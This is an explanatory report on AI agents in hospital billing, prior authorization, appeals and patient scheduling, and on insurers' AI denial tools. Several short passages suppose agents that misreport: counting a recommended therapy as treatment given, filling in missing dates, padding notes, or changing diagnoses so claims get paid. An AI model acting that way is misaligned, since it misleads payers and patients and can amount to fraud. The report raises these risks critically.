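Claims data can't settle this argument because a claim records what the hospital billed, not whether the chart supports it. A blinded re-review could settle it. An independent group would draw random charts from before and after a hospital began using the tools, remove the dates, the billed codes and any sign of AI, and have experienced coders and clinicians recode every chart under one set of rules. Suppose the hospital billed 47 percent of its admissions as complex before and 60 percent after, roughly as the fast-growing hospitals did. The rival explanations would then predict different results from the re-review.

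| If this is the whole explanation | Complex share reviewers find in the old charts | In the new charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital used to under-code | 60% | 60% |
| The hospital now over-codes | 47% | 47% |
| Patients became sicker | 47% | 60% |

The truth is probably a mixture, and the reviewers' figures would show how much each explanation contributes. Hiding the dates and codes matters because an insurer's reviewer who knows that a chart comes from the AI period may expect to find upcoding, and a reviewer who sees the billed code may simply accept it.

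AI scribes make the review harder because, if the software has padded a note, a reviewer who relies on that note will confirm the padded version. Reviewers would need to check diagnoses against laboratory values, medication orders and treatments, and compare some notes with the recordings where the hospital has kept them.

A hospital can do this itself without waiting for the industry to organize it. If it samples 300 charts from each period, the margin of error on each share is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 47 percent from 60 percent.

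## Dealing with insurers: authorizations, denied claims and appeals

A hospital deals with payers before a treatment, when it requests prior authorization, and afterwards, when a payer denies a claim. Both jobs take a lot of time, mostly spent looking up rules, copying facts from the chart and waiting for answers. Medical practices average 40 authorization requests per physician each week and spend 13 hours of physician and staff time on them, according to survey figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management*. Vendors sell agents for this work because payers' replies vary, so the software has to read each one before choosing its next step.

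### One prior authorization

For the patient with the sore knee, whose doctor has ordered an MRI, the agent first has to find out whether her policy requires authorization for the scan. It can look up the procedure in the payer's rules or query the payer's system. Healthcare Dive reports that Epic launched a tool in August 2026 that lets clinicians check this instantly. If the agent wrongly concludes that the scan needs authorization, the hospital wastes a request, but if it misses a real requirement, the hospital may do a scan that nobody pays for.

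Next, the agent finds the payer's policy on knee MRIs and works out what evidence is required. Suppose the policy requires an X-ray and six weeks of treatment without improvement. The X-ray is easy to find because it has a dated report. The treatment is harder to confirm, because a note from March may say that the doctor recommended physical therapy without showing that the patient went. A careful clerk would ask the patient, but an agent whose goal is approval may count the recommendation as treatment.

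The agent then fills in the request through a programming interface or by choosing from menus on the payer's website and attaching notes. If the form requires a start date for the therapy and the chart has none, the agent must either escalate the case or enter something. Benchmarks such as HealthAdminBench and CHI-Bench test agents on this kind of administrative work.

After submitting the request, the agent checks its status and answers the payer's questions. If the payer seems likely to refuse, the agent can ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation between the patient's doctor and a doctor working for the payer. When the approval arrives, the agent copies its number, procedure code, dates and location into the booking, because the approval may not cover the scan if a scheduler moves it to another site or a later month.

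### One denied claim

Suppose the hospital does the scan and the payer refuses to pay. The payer gives a standard reason, such as a missing authorization, but one reason can have several causes. Perhaps nobody asked for authorization, the biller left the authorization number off the claim, or the hospital billed a different procedure code from the one the payer approved. The agent has to compare the refusal with the hospital's records to find out which happened. Coding errors also cause denials.

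When an insurer denies a claim, the agent has three options. If the claim lacks a number the hospital has on file, the agent can add it and resend the claim. If the insurer has the facts wrong or has misapplied its own policy, the agent can appeal with a letter and supporting records. If the claim is hopeless or too small to pursue, the agent can write it off.

How safe it is to correct the claim depends on what the agent changes. An agent may learn from past payments that a different diagnosis gets the scan paid for. Changing the diagnosis is legitimate if the chart supports the new one and may be fraud if it doesn't. The payer's decision to pay doesn't show whether the chart supports the change.

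Much of the remaining work is checking whether payers have made a decision. These status checks are sensible to automate first because they change nothing in the payer's files. Piedmont Health handles 90 percent of its status checks without staff, according to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *How Piedmont Automated 90% of Status Checks and Cut Claim Delays* (2025). That figure is promotional and comes from a webinar notice.

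The hospital can fix most of an agent's mistakes in these two jobs before it sends anything out, but it cannot fully undo the following actions.

| Action | Why the hospital cannot fully undo it |
| --- | --- |
| Submitting an authorization request or answering a payer's question | The payer has the patient's data and the hospital's statements on file. A correction adds to the record without erasing it. |
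| Doing the scan without a required authorization | Many payers refuse to approve a treatment afterwards. |
| Resubmitting a corrected claim | The hospital has now vouched for the new contents, and the payer may pay on them. |
| Filing an appeal | Payers usually limit the number of appeals, so a weak one uses up a chance. |
| Writing off a claim | The hospital can reverse the entry in its own books, but not once the payer's deadline for appeals has passed. |

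A wrong write-off is the hardest of these mistakes to notice, because the payer has no reason to complain about it.

### What hospitals and vendors are using

Vendors announced many agents for this work in 2026. At the HIMSS health technology conference, for example, XiFin introduced an appeals agent and FinThrive added agents to its billing platform (TechTarget, *Agentic AI powers revenue cycle technology news at HIMSS26*, 2026).

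On August 26, Waystar (2026), a payment software company with more than 30,000 clients, announced what it calls the industry's first autonomous claim resubmission. Its agents interpret the payer's response, choose the next action and "automatically resubmit eligible claims". They handle both denied claims and rejected ones, which a payer's system returns without processing, often because of a formatting error. The announcement doesn't define "eligible", and the risk depends largely on which claims qualify. Filling in a missing policy number is much safer than changing a diagnosis, so a hospital should get the list of permitted changes in writing before it turns the function on.

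Waystar has published no error rate or customer results for resubmission. It says early adopters spent up to 75 percent less time on data analysis, but that is a different function. It also says payers eventually pay about 70 percent of the claims they first deny. That figure shows that reworking denials can recover money, but not that Waystar's agents pick the right claims or fix them correctly. TechTarget's *Waystar expands AI-powered agentic revenue cycle tools* repeats the company's phrase "minimal human intervention" and reports no outside test. When Waystar announced agents for authorizations and clinical appeals in January, Chris Murray of the consultancy Huron was skeptical of the general trend, saying the work is "a lot more challenging than all those releases", according to TechTarget's *Waystar adds agentic AI in move to 'autonomous' revenue cycle* (2026).

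R1, which manages billing for about 1,000 healthcare providers, agreed in August to buy Humata Health, which makes authorization software, and expected to complete the deal by the end of September. R1 (2026) describes Humata's authorizations as "touchless". According to Pulse 2.0's *R1 To Acquire Humata Health*, the software monitors payers' policies, determines whether a treatment needs authorization, assembles the clinical evidence and manages the request until final approval.

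Humata says payers approve up to 96 percent of its requests at the first attempt. "Up to" suggests a best case, but Fierce Healthcare's *R1 acquiring Humata Health to bolster AI-powered prior authorizations* (2026) omits those words. It also repeats executives' claims of 30 percent fewer write-offs and 83 percent fewer rescheduled appointments. Even if the 96 percent is accurate, it needs a comparison. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, approved about 94 percent of requests in 2023, denying 3.2 million out of nearly 50 million. Humata's customers may request treatments that are harder to get approved, which would make 96 percent impressive, but the company would have to show their approval rate before they used its product.

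Mount Sinai in New York and RUSH in Chicago work with the vendor Adonis, whose agents investigate denied claims and phone insurers for information. Adonis says it makes tens of thousands of these calls a week across all its customers. This account comes from *3 ways AI is changing the healthcare revenue cycle* (Gayton, 2026), which covers an Adonis-branded interview series. Salonia Brown, who runs Mount Sinai's revenue cycle, warned that a hospital without clear workflows and someone responsible for exceptions is "digitizing dysfunction". An escalation that nobody answers can do as much harm as a wrong submission, because the appeal deadline passes in both cases.

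Tampa General Hospital in Florida uses agents to follow up claims, manage denials and write appeal letters, with tools from Palantir, Epic and Anthropic. Its revenue cycle chief, Paul Chausse Jr., says staff describe the problem and the desired outcome, and the agent "goes out and solves the problem" (Scheetz, 2026, *'It's no longer a theory. It's here'*). This sounds highly autonomous, but it isn't clear from his description whether anyone reads the appeal letters before they go out. He gave no figures on results.

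Athelas sells mainly to clinics. Its Practice Manager suite, released on August 5, has different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. An assistant drafts corrections to denied claims for staff to approve, while the software posts payments on its own. Athelas told the Los Angeles Times that Raleigh Orthopaedic cut its billing team's pending items by 81.5 percent in a week by automating the review of authorization denials, but some of those items may have been wrongly written off. Oxford Physical Therapy Centers, a customer, said it had reduced authorization denials by 13 percent in one month. That smaller figure is more relevant, but one month is a short time, and denials vary anyway.

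| System | What the software does | Degree of autonomy | Who vouches for the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waystar's claim resolution agents | Resubmit eligible rejected and denied claims | Acts without routine review, unless the hospital adds an audit | Waystar, with no results for resubmission |
| Humata, which R1 agreed to buy | Handles authorization requests from policy check to approval | Acts without routine review in touchless cases, whose share is unclear | Humata's executives |
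| Adonis, at Mount Sinai and RUSH | Investigates denials and phones insurers | Makes calls by itself; unclear for corrections and appeals | Adonis, for the number of calls |
| Tampa General's agents | Follow up claims, manage denials and write appeals | Unclear | A hospital executive, without figures |
| Athelas Practice Manager | Drafts claim corrections and posts payments | Acts after approval for corrections; posts payments by itself | Athelas and its customers, without an audit |

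The Los Angeles Times found no peer-reviewed study of how agent-run billing software affects claim accuracy, denial rates or staffing. It also wrote that none of Athelas, Waystar and Athenahealth describes an agent that closes a denial before a person approves the correction. That seems to conflict with Waystar's August announcement, and a buyer should ask Waystar which account is right.

### What language models leave out of authorization letters

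Researchers have tested one step, writing the letter that argues for a treatment, more closely than the others. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) gave three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 45 invented cases, nine each from rheumatology, psychiatry, oncology, cardiology and orthopedics. Each model wrote one letter per case, for a total of 135. The prompt gave the diagnosis, the treatment, the patient's history and the insurance plan, but left out the insurer's approval criteria to test what the models had already learned about insurers.

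The researchers scored each letter from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including clinical accuracy, the argument for medical necessity and the record of earlier treatments. Out of 12 points, GPT-4o averaged 11.69, Gemini 11.82 and Claude 11.98. The models differed most in anticipating the insurer's objections. Sixteen cases involved step therapy, in which the insurer requires the patient to try other, usually cheaper, treatments first. GPT-4o fully anticipated a step therapy objection in 8 of these cases, Gemini in 14 and Claude in 15.

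Awan and Raza then counted administrative details that the main score did not cover. The table shows how many of each model's 45 letters included each detail.

| Detail | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing code for the treatment | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| How long the authorization should last | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Place of service | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |
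| Offer of a peer-to-peer review | 42 | 28 | 44 |

A request without a billing code or place of service may stall even if its argument is strong. Awan and Raza suggest that models omit these details because their training data includes plenty of clinical writing and very little from payers' manuals. The prompt probably contributed too, since it supplied the diagnosis code but no billing code. Omitting a code that wasn't supplied is arguably better than recalling one from memory, and the count shows only whether a code was present, not whether it was right. Either way, it makes sense to do as the researchers propose and have ordinary software take the codes, dates and location from the hospital's records, while the model writes only the argument. Newer models may contain more information about payers, but no model can reliably supply the location of a planned scan without access to the booking.

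The high clinical scores are weaker evidence than they look. The invented patient histories were complete and tidy, so the models were never tested on a chart that recommends physical therapy without saying whether it took place. A manual audit of the automatic scoring raised 62 scores and lowered none, but the researchers did not check systematically for scores that were too high. They report no invented clinical facts in any of the 135 letters, but they checked only five in detail. By the same calculation as in the coding audit, five letters without errors alone can't rule out an error rate as high as 45 percent. The paper also contradicts itself by listing four cases in which all three models lost points while counting only one in which Claude did.

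In that case, which is close to the knee example, the patient wanted hyaluronic acid injections for arthritic knees. Medicare Advantage plans require steroid injections and physical therapy to have failed first. All three letters included the relevant history, but none connected it to this requirement. Nobody sent the letters to an insurer, so the study can't show how often such an omission leads to a refusal.

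### How payers automate their side

Insurers have been automating their decisions too. In a 2024 survey of 93 large insurers by state insurance regulators, 84 percent used AI for some purpose, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. That figure counts any use of AI, not just refusing care, so it has the same weakness as the hospital surveys. More concerning, Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* reports that many insurers neither document how accurate their models are nor test them for bias.

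The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Families of patients who have since died allege that UnitedHealth used it to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the "90 percent error rate" often cited in news reports and social media posts to the complaint. According to the complaint, about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, so the figure is almost no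 evidence of whether the other denials were wrong.

In February 2025 a judge let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested, at least in part, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the court reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of a class of patients. As of October 2026 the court had not certified a class, and the main allegations had not gone to trial.

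Cigna's PxDx software raises a different problem, because it formally denied claims only after a doctor approved the denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that Cigna doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. A doctor who approves denials in bulk without reading them adds very little protection. Hospitals that have one employee release hundreds of AI-written appeals an hour would have the same problem. In the ongoing lawsuit over PxDx, the plaintiffs asked a California federal court on October 30, 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

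In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. The model requires prior authorization in traditional Medicare for selected services, including steroid injections into the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. A qualified clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*, the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for speed, accuracy and doctors' experience of the process. They therefore still have an incentive to refuse care, though the adjustment weakens it.

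One of the six is Humata, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). If a hospital there buys Humata's product, the same company could both prepare and judge the hospital's requests.

WISeR has clearly reduced care, but nobody knows yet whether patients needed the care they lost. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the lost care was "wasteful or necessary". Better decisions could explain the fall, but so could delays that led patients and doctors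 to give up, and there were delays. Within three months, CMS had sent queries or demands for corrective plans to at least four of the six companies, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS and that are described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. In Texas, officials and the company there estimated that only 62 percent of requests were approved on the first try, according to Washington Post reporting cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

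A House committee voted in June to cut off WISeR's funding, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), but Senate Republicans defeated a repeal over the summer. As of November the program was still running, and internal CMS documents included plans to expand it.

A separate federal rule, CMS-0057-F, is meant to speed up authorization in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and some other plans. Since January 1, 2026, most publicly funded plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days (Undark, 2026), though faster decisions can still be wrong. From January 2027, plans must also accept requests through a standard programming interface. Private insurers have separately promised to answer at least 80 percent of electronic approval requests in real time that year. If the interface works, agents won't need to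 click through payers' websites as often, which should prevent some of the mistakes caused by menus and required fields.

### Whether automation on both sides improves decisions

Critics argue that when hospitals and payers both automate, they exchange more messages without making better decisions. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that AI reduces the administrative burden on individual organizations, but concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising costs. *The AI Arms Race* (Pennic, 2026) attributes the lack of overall savings to more authorization requests, more complex billing and more back-and-forth. Healthcare Economist (2026) reports that each authorization is getting cheaper while the number of interactions grows. One provider complained that their review queue keeps growing because bots keep asking questions.

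The number of appeals would rise because agents would make them cheaper to file. An appeal is worth filing when the chance of winning times the amount at stake exceeds the cost of filing. If an appeal costs $50 in staff time, a $200 claim is worth appealing only if the chance of success is above 25 percent. If an agent cuts the cost to $1, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent, and the hospital should appeal nearly every denial.

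Suppose a hospital has 10,000 denied claims of $200 each, and the payer spends $30 reviewing each appeal. The hospital has a 60 percent chance of winning each appeal for 2,000 of the claims, a 15 percent chance for 3,000 and a 2 percent chance for the remaining 5,000. These invented numbers illustrate who bears the cost.

| | Appeals cost the hospital $50 | Appeals cost the hospital $1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
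| Appeals filed | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals won | 1,200 | 1,750 |
| Hospital's cost | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Payer's cost | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Combined cost | $160,000 | $310,000 |

The hospital is much better off, since it spends $90,000 less and collects $110,000 more. But the combined cost nearly doubles, and only about 7 percent of the 8,000 extra appeals succeed. The payer now has a strong reason to automate its own reviews. If it also gets its cost down to $1 per appeal, the combined cost falls to $20,000, so an arms race doesn't have to be expensive. But the payer could then afford to require authorization for more services and ask more questions about each request. The researchers at Stanford HAI also fear that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process".

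The best reply is that expensive appeals protect payers that wrongly deny claims. If a payer wrongly refuses a $40 claim, a $50 appeal loses money even when the hospital is certain to win, so a payer that knows this can refuse small claims without much risk. If an appeal costs $1, the same claim is worth appealing whenever the chance of success is above 2.5 percent, and the payer can no longer expect to profit from wrongly refusing it. On this view, the 550 extra wins in the example are claims the payer should have paid in the first place, and the extra appeals should decline once payers stop making denials they expect to be overturned.

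Patients have even more to gain, because they rarely appeal. Consumers appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2023, and insurers upheld their decision in 56 percent of those appeals, according to KFF figures in the same issue of Becker's Hospital Review. Claimable, a startup, writes and files appeals for patients for $50. About 4,000 people have used it, and about three in four had their denials reversed. But people who pay for an appeal probably have stronger cases than average. Claimable also sends some letters to executives, politicians and journalists, and an insurer may give in to that pressure even if the original denial was correct.

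Success rates on appeal don't show how many denials were wrong, because they leave out the denials nobody challenged. Of the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all, since the other 88 percent were never appealed. Critics of insurers tend to assume that the unchallenged denials were wrong just as often. Insurers can reply that people appeal the cases they expect to win.

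A blinded review like the one for billing codes would answer this. Independent clinicians would judge a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. If 40 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong, the extra appeals would be correcting a serious failure and would probably be worth their cost, but if only 2 percent were wrong, most of the extra appeals would be waste.

A hospital can run a smaller version. It would randomly pick 400 denials it was about to write off, check that each claim is accurate, appeal them all and count how many appeals succeed. That would give the success rate to within about 5 percentage points. Its clinicians should also judge some of the cases without seeing the payer's decisions, because an overloaded payer may approve weak appeals or reject strong ones without reading them.

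Measuring the effect on the whole system requires several years of data from both hospitals and insurers: how often insurers refuse at first, how many messages and staff hours each case takes, how long patients wait, and how many cases end in treatment or payment. If easier appeals make insurers more careful, wrongful first refusals should fall, and appeals should fall after them. If the critics are right, messages will keep increasing while about the same patients get treated and about the same claims get paid.

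## Booking patients and filling clinic and operating room time

Once the payer approves the knee scan, the patient needs an appointment. A booking error can send her to the wrong clinic or leave her waiting weeks for the right visit. Hospitals use software to book visits with patients by phone or text, keep clinic slots full, and move operating room time from surgeons who won't use it to surgeons who will.

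### How an agent books a visit

Amazon Connect Health, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is one of the better documented products. AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* lists the steps. The software first confirms who is calling and identifies that the caller wants an appointment. The booking agent then finds a doctor from the patient's care team, checks the insurance and asks which days and times the caller prefers. It offers open slots from the hospital's records system, books the one the caller picks and sends a confirmation.

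The hospital writes part of the decision rule, such as which visit types exist and which symptoms each specialist treats. The language model supplies the rest by interpreting what the caller says. "I need someone to look at my knee" could call for a first visit, a follow-up or an injection, and each needs a different length of time and perhaps a different doctor. The calendar prevents the agent from booking a slot already taken, but the agent can still book the wrong kind of visit.

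According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*, the hospital chooses whether the agent books appointments directly or passes the patient's preferences to a scheduler, who makes the booking. When the agent books directly, no one routinely reviews its bookings unless someone checks them afterwards. A wrong booking is easy to correct on the day the agent makes it, but it gets harder to correct as the visit approaches because the hospital has less time to find another patient for the slot.

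### What hospitals report

AWS launched Amazon Connect Health on March 5, 2026. *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026) calls the product generally available, but the booking agent was still a preview version for early customers to try. The booking agent was generally available by November 17, when AWS announced agents for prescriptions, portal passwords and general questions, so few hospitals can have used it for long.

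The best-known results come from UC San Diego Health and concern identity checks, not booking. In March Amazon reported that the health system was saving one minute per call and 630 staff hours a week, and that 30 percent fewer callers were hanging up before anyone answered. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that AWS gave the same figures in November and added that the average call had lasted four minutes. The figures are consistent with the health system's 3.2 million patient interactions a year, since saving 630 hours a week at one minute per call implies about 38,000 calls a week, or 2 million a year. But they come from the vendor, and they don't show whether the agent sometimes opened the wrong patient's record.

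Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the identity check since June, on thousands of calls a week. Its head of patient access told AWS that Temple would add prescriptions, passwords and general questions next, but he didn't mention booking.

Call containment is the share of calls an agent finishes without passing them to staff, and the usual example of high containment is Catholic Health, on Long Island. Becker's Hospital Review covered a conference session where Catholic Health presented its results with its vendor, Notable. The goal was to contain 30 percent of calls, and the agent contained 54 percent on its first day and later 64 percent. These calls came to the help desk for the patient portal, mostly from people who had forgotten a password or username. Containment is a fairly good measure for password resets, because the caller finds out at once whether the reset worked, but it is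 a much worse measure for booking.

Catholic Health also reported saving $60,000 in two months. The help desk received about 5,000 calls a month, which cost $10 each. Containing 60 percent of them would save exactly $60,000 over two months, so the figure seems to count every contained call as a solved problem and leave out the vendor's fee. The health system has since started using text messages for referrals in more than 50 specialties, with a "conversion rate" of 20 percent, presumably the share of patients who go on to book. It has also put voice agents on its main patient lines, which take about 600,000 calls a year, but so far the agents only identify callers and route them.

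Community Health Network uses agents from Qualtrics on its urgent care website. When a patient abandons an online booking, the agents ask how far the patient will travel and on which day, then rank the options. TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?* reports 4,300 views a month and 95 percent satisfaction among users, but not how many abandoned bookings the agents recovered. According to PolyAI (2026), PDS Health, which supports more than 1,100 dental and medical offices, has let a PolyAI agent reschedule visits since June, and the first live rescheduling took place within days. The announcement doesn't include an error rate.

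### Why a contained call is not a correct appointment

A call counts as contained if no staff member took part. Suppose 1,000 people call to book and 640 of the calls are contained, matching Catholic Health's 64 percent. Of those callers, 50 hang up without booking, 70 get the wrong type of visit or the wrong site, and 40 have to call back to change something. The agent gives only 480 callers, or 48 percent of the 1,000, what they needed in one call. Some vendors may not count the hang-ups as contained, but the other 110 failures look like successes on the day of the call.

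Counting bookings is only slightly better than counting calls the agent handles without passing them to staff. Clay Bavor, a co-founder of the vendor Sierra, said in November that one of its agents had doubled mammogram bookings for an unnamed client. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) points out that he gave no number for completed screenings. It suggests counting the patients who were due for a mammogram, those the agent reached, those who accepted a slot and those who had the exam.

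Suppose a clinic used to book 1,000 mammograms and complete 800. The agent books 2,000, but the 1,000 extra patients are harder to bring in and only 400 of them come. Bookings have doubled, while completed screenings have risen by half, to 1,200. That is still a good result, but Sierra charges only when its agent succeeds, so what the clinic pays for depends on how the contract defines success.

For ordinary visits, a hospital can measure four more things without much trouble:

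- the share of callers who contact the hospital again about the same visit within a week
- the share of bookings that staff have to change before or on the day
- the share of booked patients who attend and get the care they called about
- the number of days from the call to the visit, compared with similar bookings made by staff

An agent can answer calls at midnight, but it can't create more appointment slots. Patients in American cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, according to a 2025 survey that Kayser cites. An agent that takes the first slot a caller accepts may do worse than a scheduler who knows that another clinic has openings this week. The cleanest way to compare them is to assign calls randomly to staff or the agent, then follow both groups of patients until their visits. Otherwise, the agent will look better simply because staff get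 the difficult calls.

### When a booking call goes wrong

The most dangerous failure is missing an urgent symptom that a patient mentions during a routine request. Suppose a man calls to move his checkup and adds that his chest has felt tight since breakfast. A good receptionist would stop and get a nurse. An agent that treats the remark as irrelevant may simply offer him a new appointment, and the call will count as contained, meaning handled without staff. The hospital can look for such cases by searching the transcripts of completed bookings for symptoms and by checking which patients went to an emergency department within a few days of a booking call.

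The escalation rule should stop the booking as soon as a caller mentions a symptom on a list written by the hospital's clinicians. The agent should then transfer the call to a nurse, or tell the caller to dial 911 if no nurse can answer at once, without judging how serious the symptom is. A fixed list will miss a caller who describes chest pain as an elephant sitting on him, so a language model should also check for urgent symptoms, and a match from either should trigger the transfer. AWS says its agents transfer medical concerns immediately and that it uses fixed rules for situations that need a person, but it doesn't say how many urgent remarks the agents miss.

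A sensitive rule takes up staff time. Suppose 20 callers in 10,000 have an urgent symptom, and the agent catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everyone else. Nurses receive 19 urgent calls and about 200 that aren't urgent, and one urgent caller gets a routine appointment. A manager who wants the agent to handle more calls without a transfer will see 200 needless transfers and may want to loosen the rule. The clinicians who wrote the list should have to approve any such change.

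An agent on Community Health Network's website can weaken a safety check while helping patients book urgent care. Patients must tick a box to confirm that their symptoms are not an emergency. Some overlook the box and can't continue, so the agent shows them where it is. This helps patients who missed it, but others may have left it blank because they weren't sure whether their symptoms were an emergency. The agent should ask patients about their symptoms, or offer to connect them with a nurse, before it points to the box.

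The agent may also identify the wrong patient. Two women may share a name and birth date, or a mother may call about her son and the agent may open her record because it recognizes her number. The clinic discovers the mistake when a reminder reaches a stranger, or when a patient arrives and the front desk has no booking for her. By then the agent may have told one person about another's care. The agent should transfer the call if more than one record fits, if any required detail doesn't match, or if the caller is acting for someone else without permission on file. It should never read out details for the caller to confirm. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs* says the product blocks attempts to bypass the identity check, but blocking those attempts wouldn't catch an honest caller matched to the wrong chart.

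Wrong visit types are probably more common and do less harm each time. The agent books a 20-minute follow-up for a patient who needs a 40-minute first visit, or schedules a knee scan at a site the payer hasn't authorized. Staff find the mistake on the day of the visit, or the billing office finds it when the payer denies the claim. Bavor says that primary care and specialist offices may use different codes for the same visit, so an agent that has learned one office's codes can choose the wrong visit type at another. The agent should escalate when the caller's request doesn't match the doctor's order, or when two visit types still fit after a couple of questions.

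Callers whose language the agent handles badly can be harder to spot. Some hang up, and others say yes to whatever they hear and then miss the visit. As of July, AWS's booking agent worked only in English, while PolyAI claims its agent supports more than 75 languages. The number of languages is weak evidence of accuracy in any one of them, especially when a caller with an accent names a medicine over a bad line. Comparing hang-ups, transfers and missed visits by the language in the patient's record would reveal the problem. A hospital can also send callers to an interpreter when the record lists a language the agent doesn't support, and transfer anyone the agent has failed to understand twice.

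AWS gives an example of an escalation that should work well. After booking, a patient asks for an exam room with wheelchair access. The agent transfers her to a staff member and sends a summary of the booking and the reason for the transfer, so she doesn't have to start again.

### Filling cancelled slots and double-booking likely no-shows

Even a correct booking is wasted if the patient doesn't come. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) describes how the absent patient goes without care, the clinician sits idle, and someone else who wanted an appointment that day was told there were none.

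If a patient cancels in advance, software can offer the slot to people on a waiting list. It uses the type and length of the visit, the doctor, the site and each waiting patient's preferences. It usually chooses whom to text by a fixed rule, then books the first person to accept, generally without human review. Texting twenty people at once favors those who can check their phones during working hours. Texting them one at a time in order of medical need gives the sickest patient the first chance, but the slot may go unfilled.

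Patients who do not show up leave no time for this, so some clinics book two people into one slot when a predictive model rates them as likely no-shows. The model uses information such as past attendance, the day of the week and how far ahead the visit was booked. An optimizer then schedules the patients to keep down the combined total of patient waiting, clinician idle time and overtime. With the least autonomy, the software gives a scheduler the risk score, and the scheduler decides whether to double-book. With the most, the software opens the extra slot itself, and the patient who takes it cannot tell that someone else has the same time.

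Some hospitals and vendors limit double-booking. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* proposes at most two double-bookings in a four-hour session at West Virginia University's clinics, both toward the middle of the session. The British company Deep Medical first tries extra reminders or a free ride, then uses what it calls backup booking. It says this fills about 45 percent of the slots that would still have gone unused, according to TriplePundit's *AI Is Tackling One of Healthcare’s Biggest Problems*.

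### Who waits when the clinic double-books

Suppose two patients share a 30-minute slot and each has a 40 percent risk of missing the visit. Both come 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), exactly one comes 48 percent of the time, and neither comes 16 percent of the time. Double-booking has cut the chance of an empty slot from 40 percent to 16 percent. If each patient had a 10 percent risk instead, both would come 81 percent of the time. Scheduling software designed to avoid overlapping visits will therefore pair patients with a high predicted risk of missing theirs.

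The delay also spreads to later slots. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five patients and four slots. Patients A and B are likely to attend, while C, D and E are less likely. If C, D and E each have a 40 percent risk of not attending and every visit lasts 30 minutes, the average waits are as follows.

| Slot | Patient | Average wait for a patient who comes |
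| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | A | 0 minutes |
| 9:30 | D and E | 9 minutes each |
| 10:00 | C | 11 minutes |
| 10:30 | B | 6 minutes |

The extra waiting falls mostly on patients who show up after the model predicted they would miss their appointments.

In the United States, Black patients miss more appointments on average, for reasons that include low income and poor transport. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) calculated how this affects waiting times, using records from a large specialty clinic (about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's news report *Study*). Scheduling by the standard method made Black patients wait about 30 percent longer than other patients. Accurate predictions were enough to cause this, because the optimizer used them to determine which patients bore the risk of two people arriving for the same slot.

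Shanklin and colleagues then tried four changes, two to the predictions and two to the optimizer's objective, the quantity it tries to minimize. They report how each change affected the difference in waiting time and the overall quality of the schedule.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: predict each patient's risk and minimize total cost | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
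| Give every patient the same risk | None | 14% |
| Predict risk without socioeconomic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

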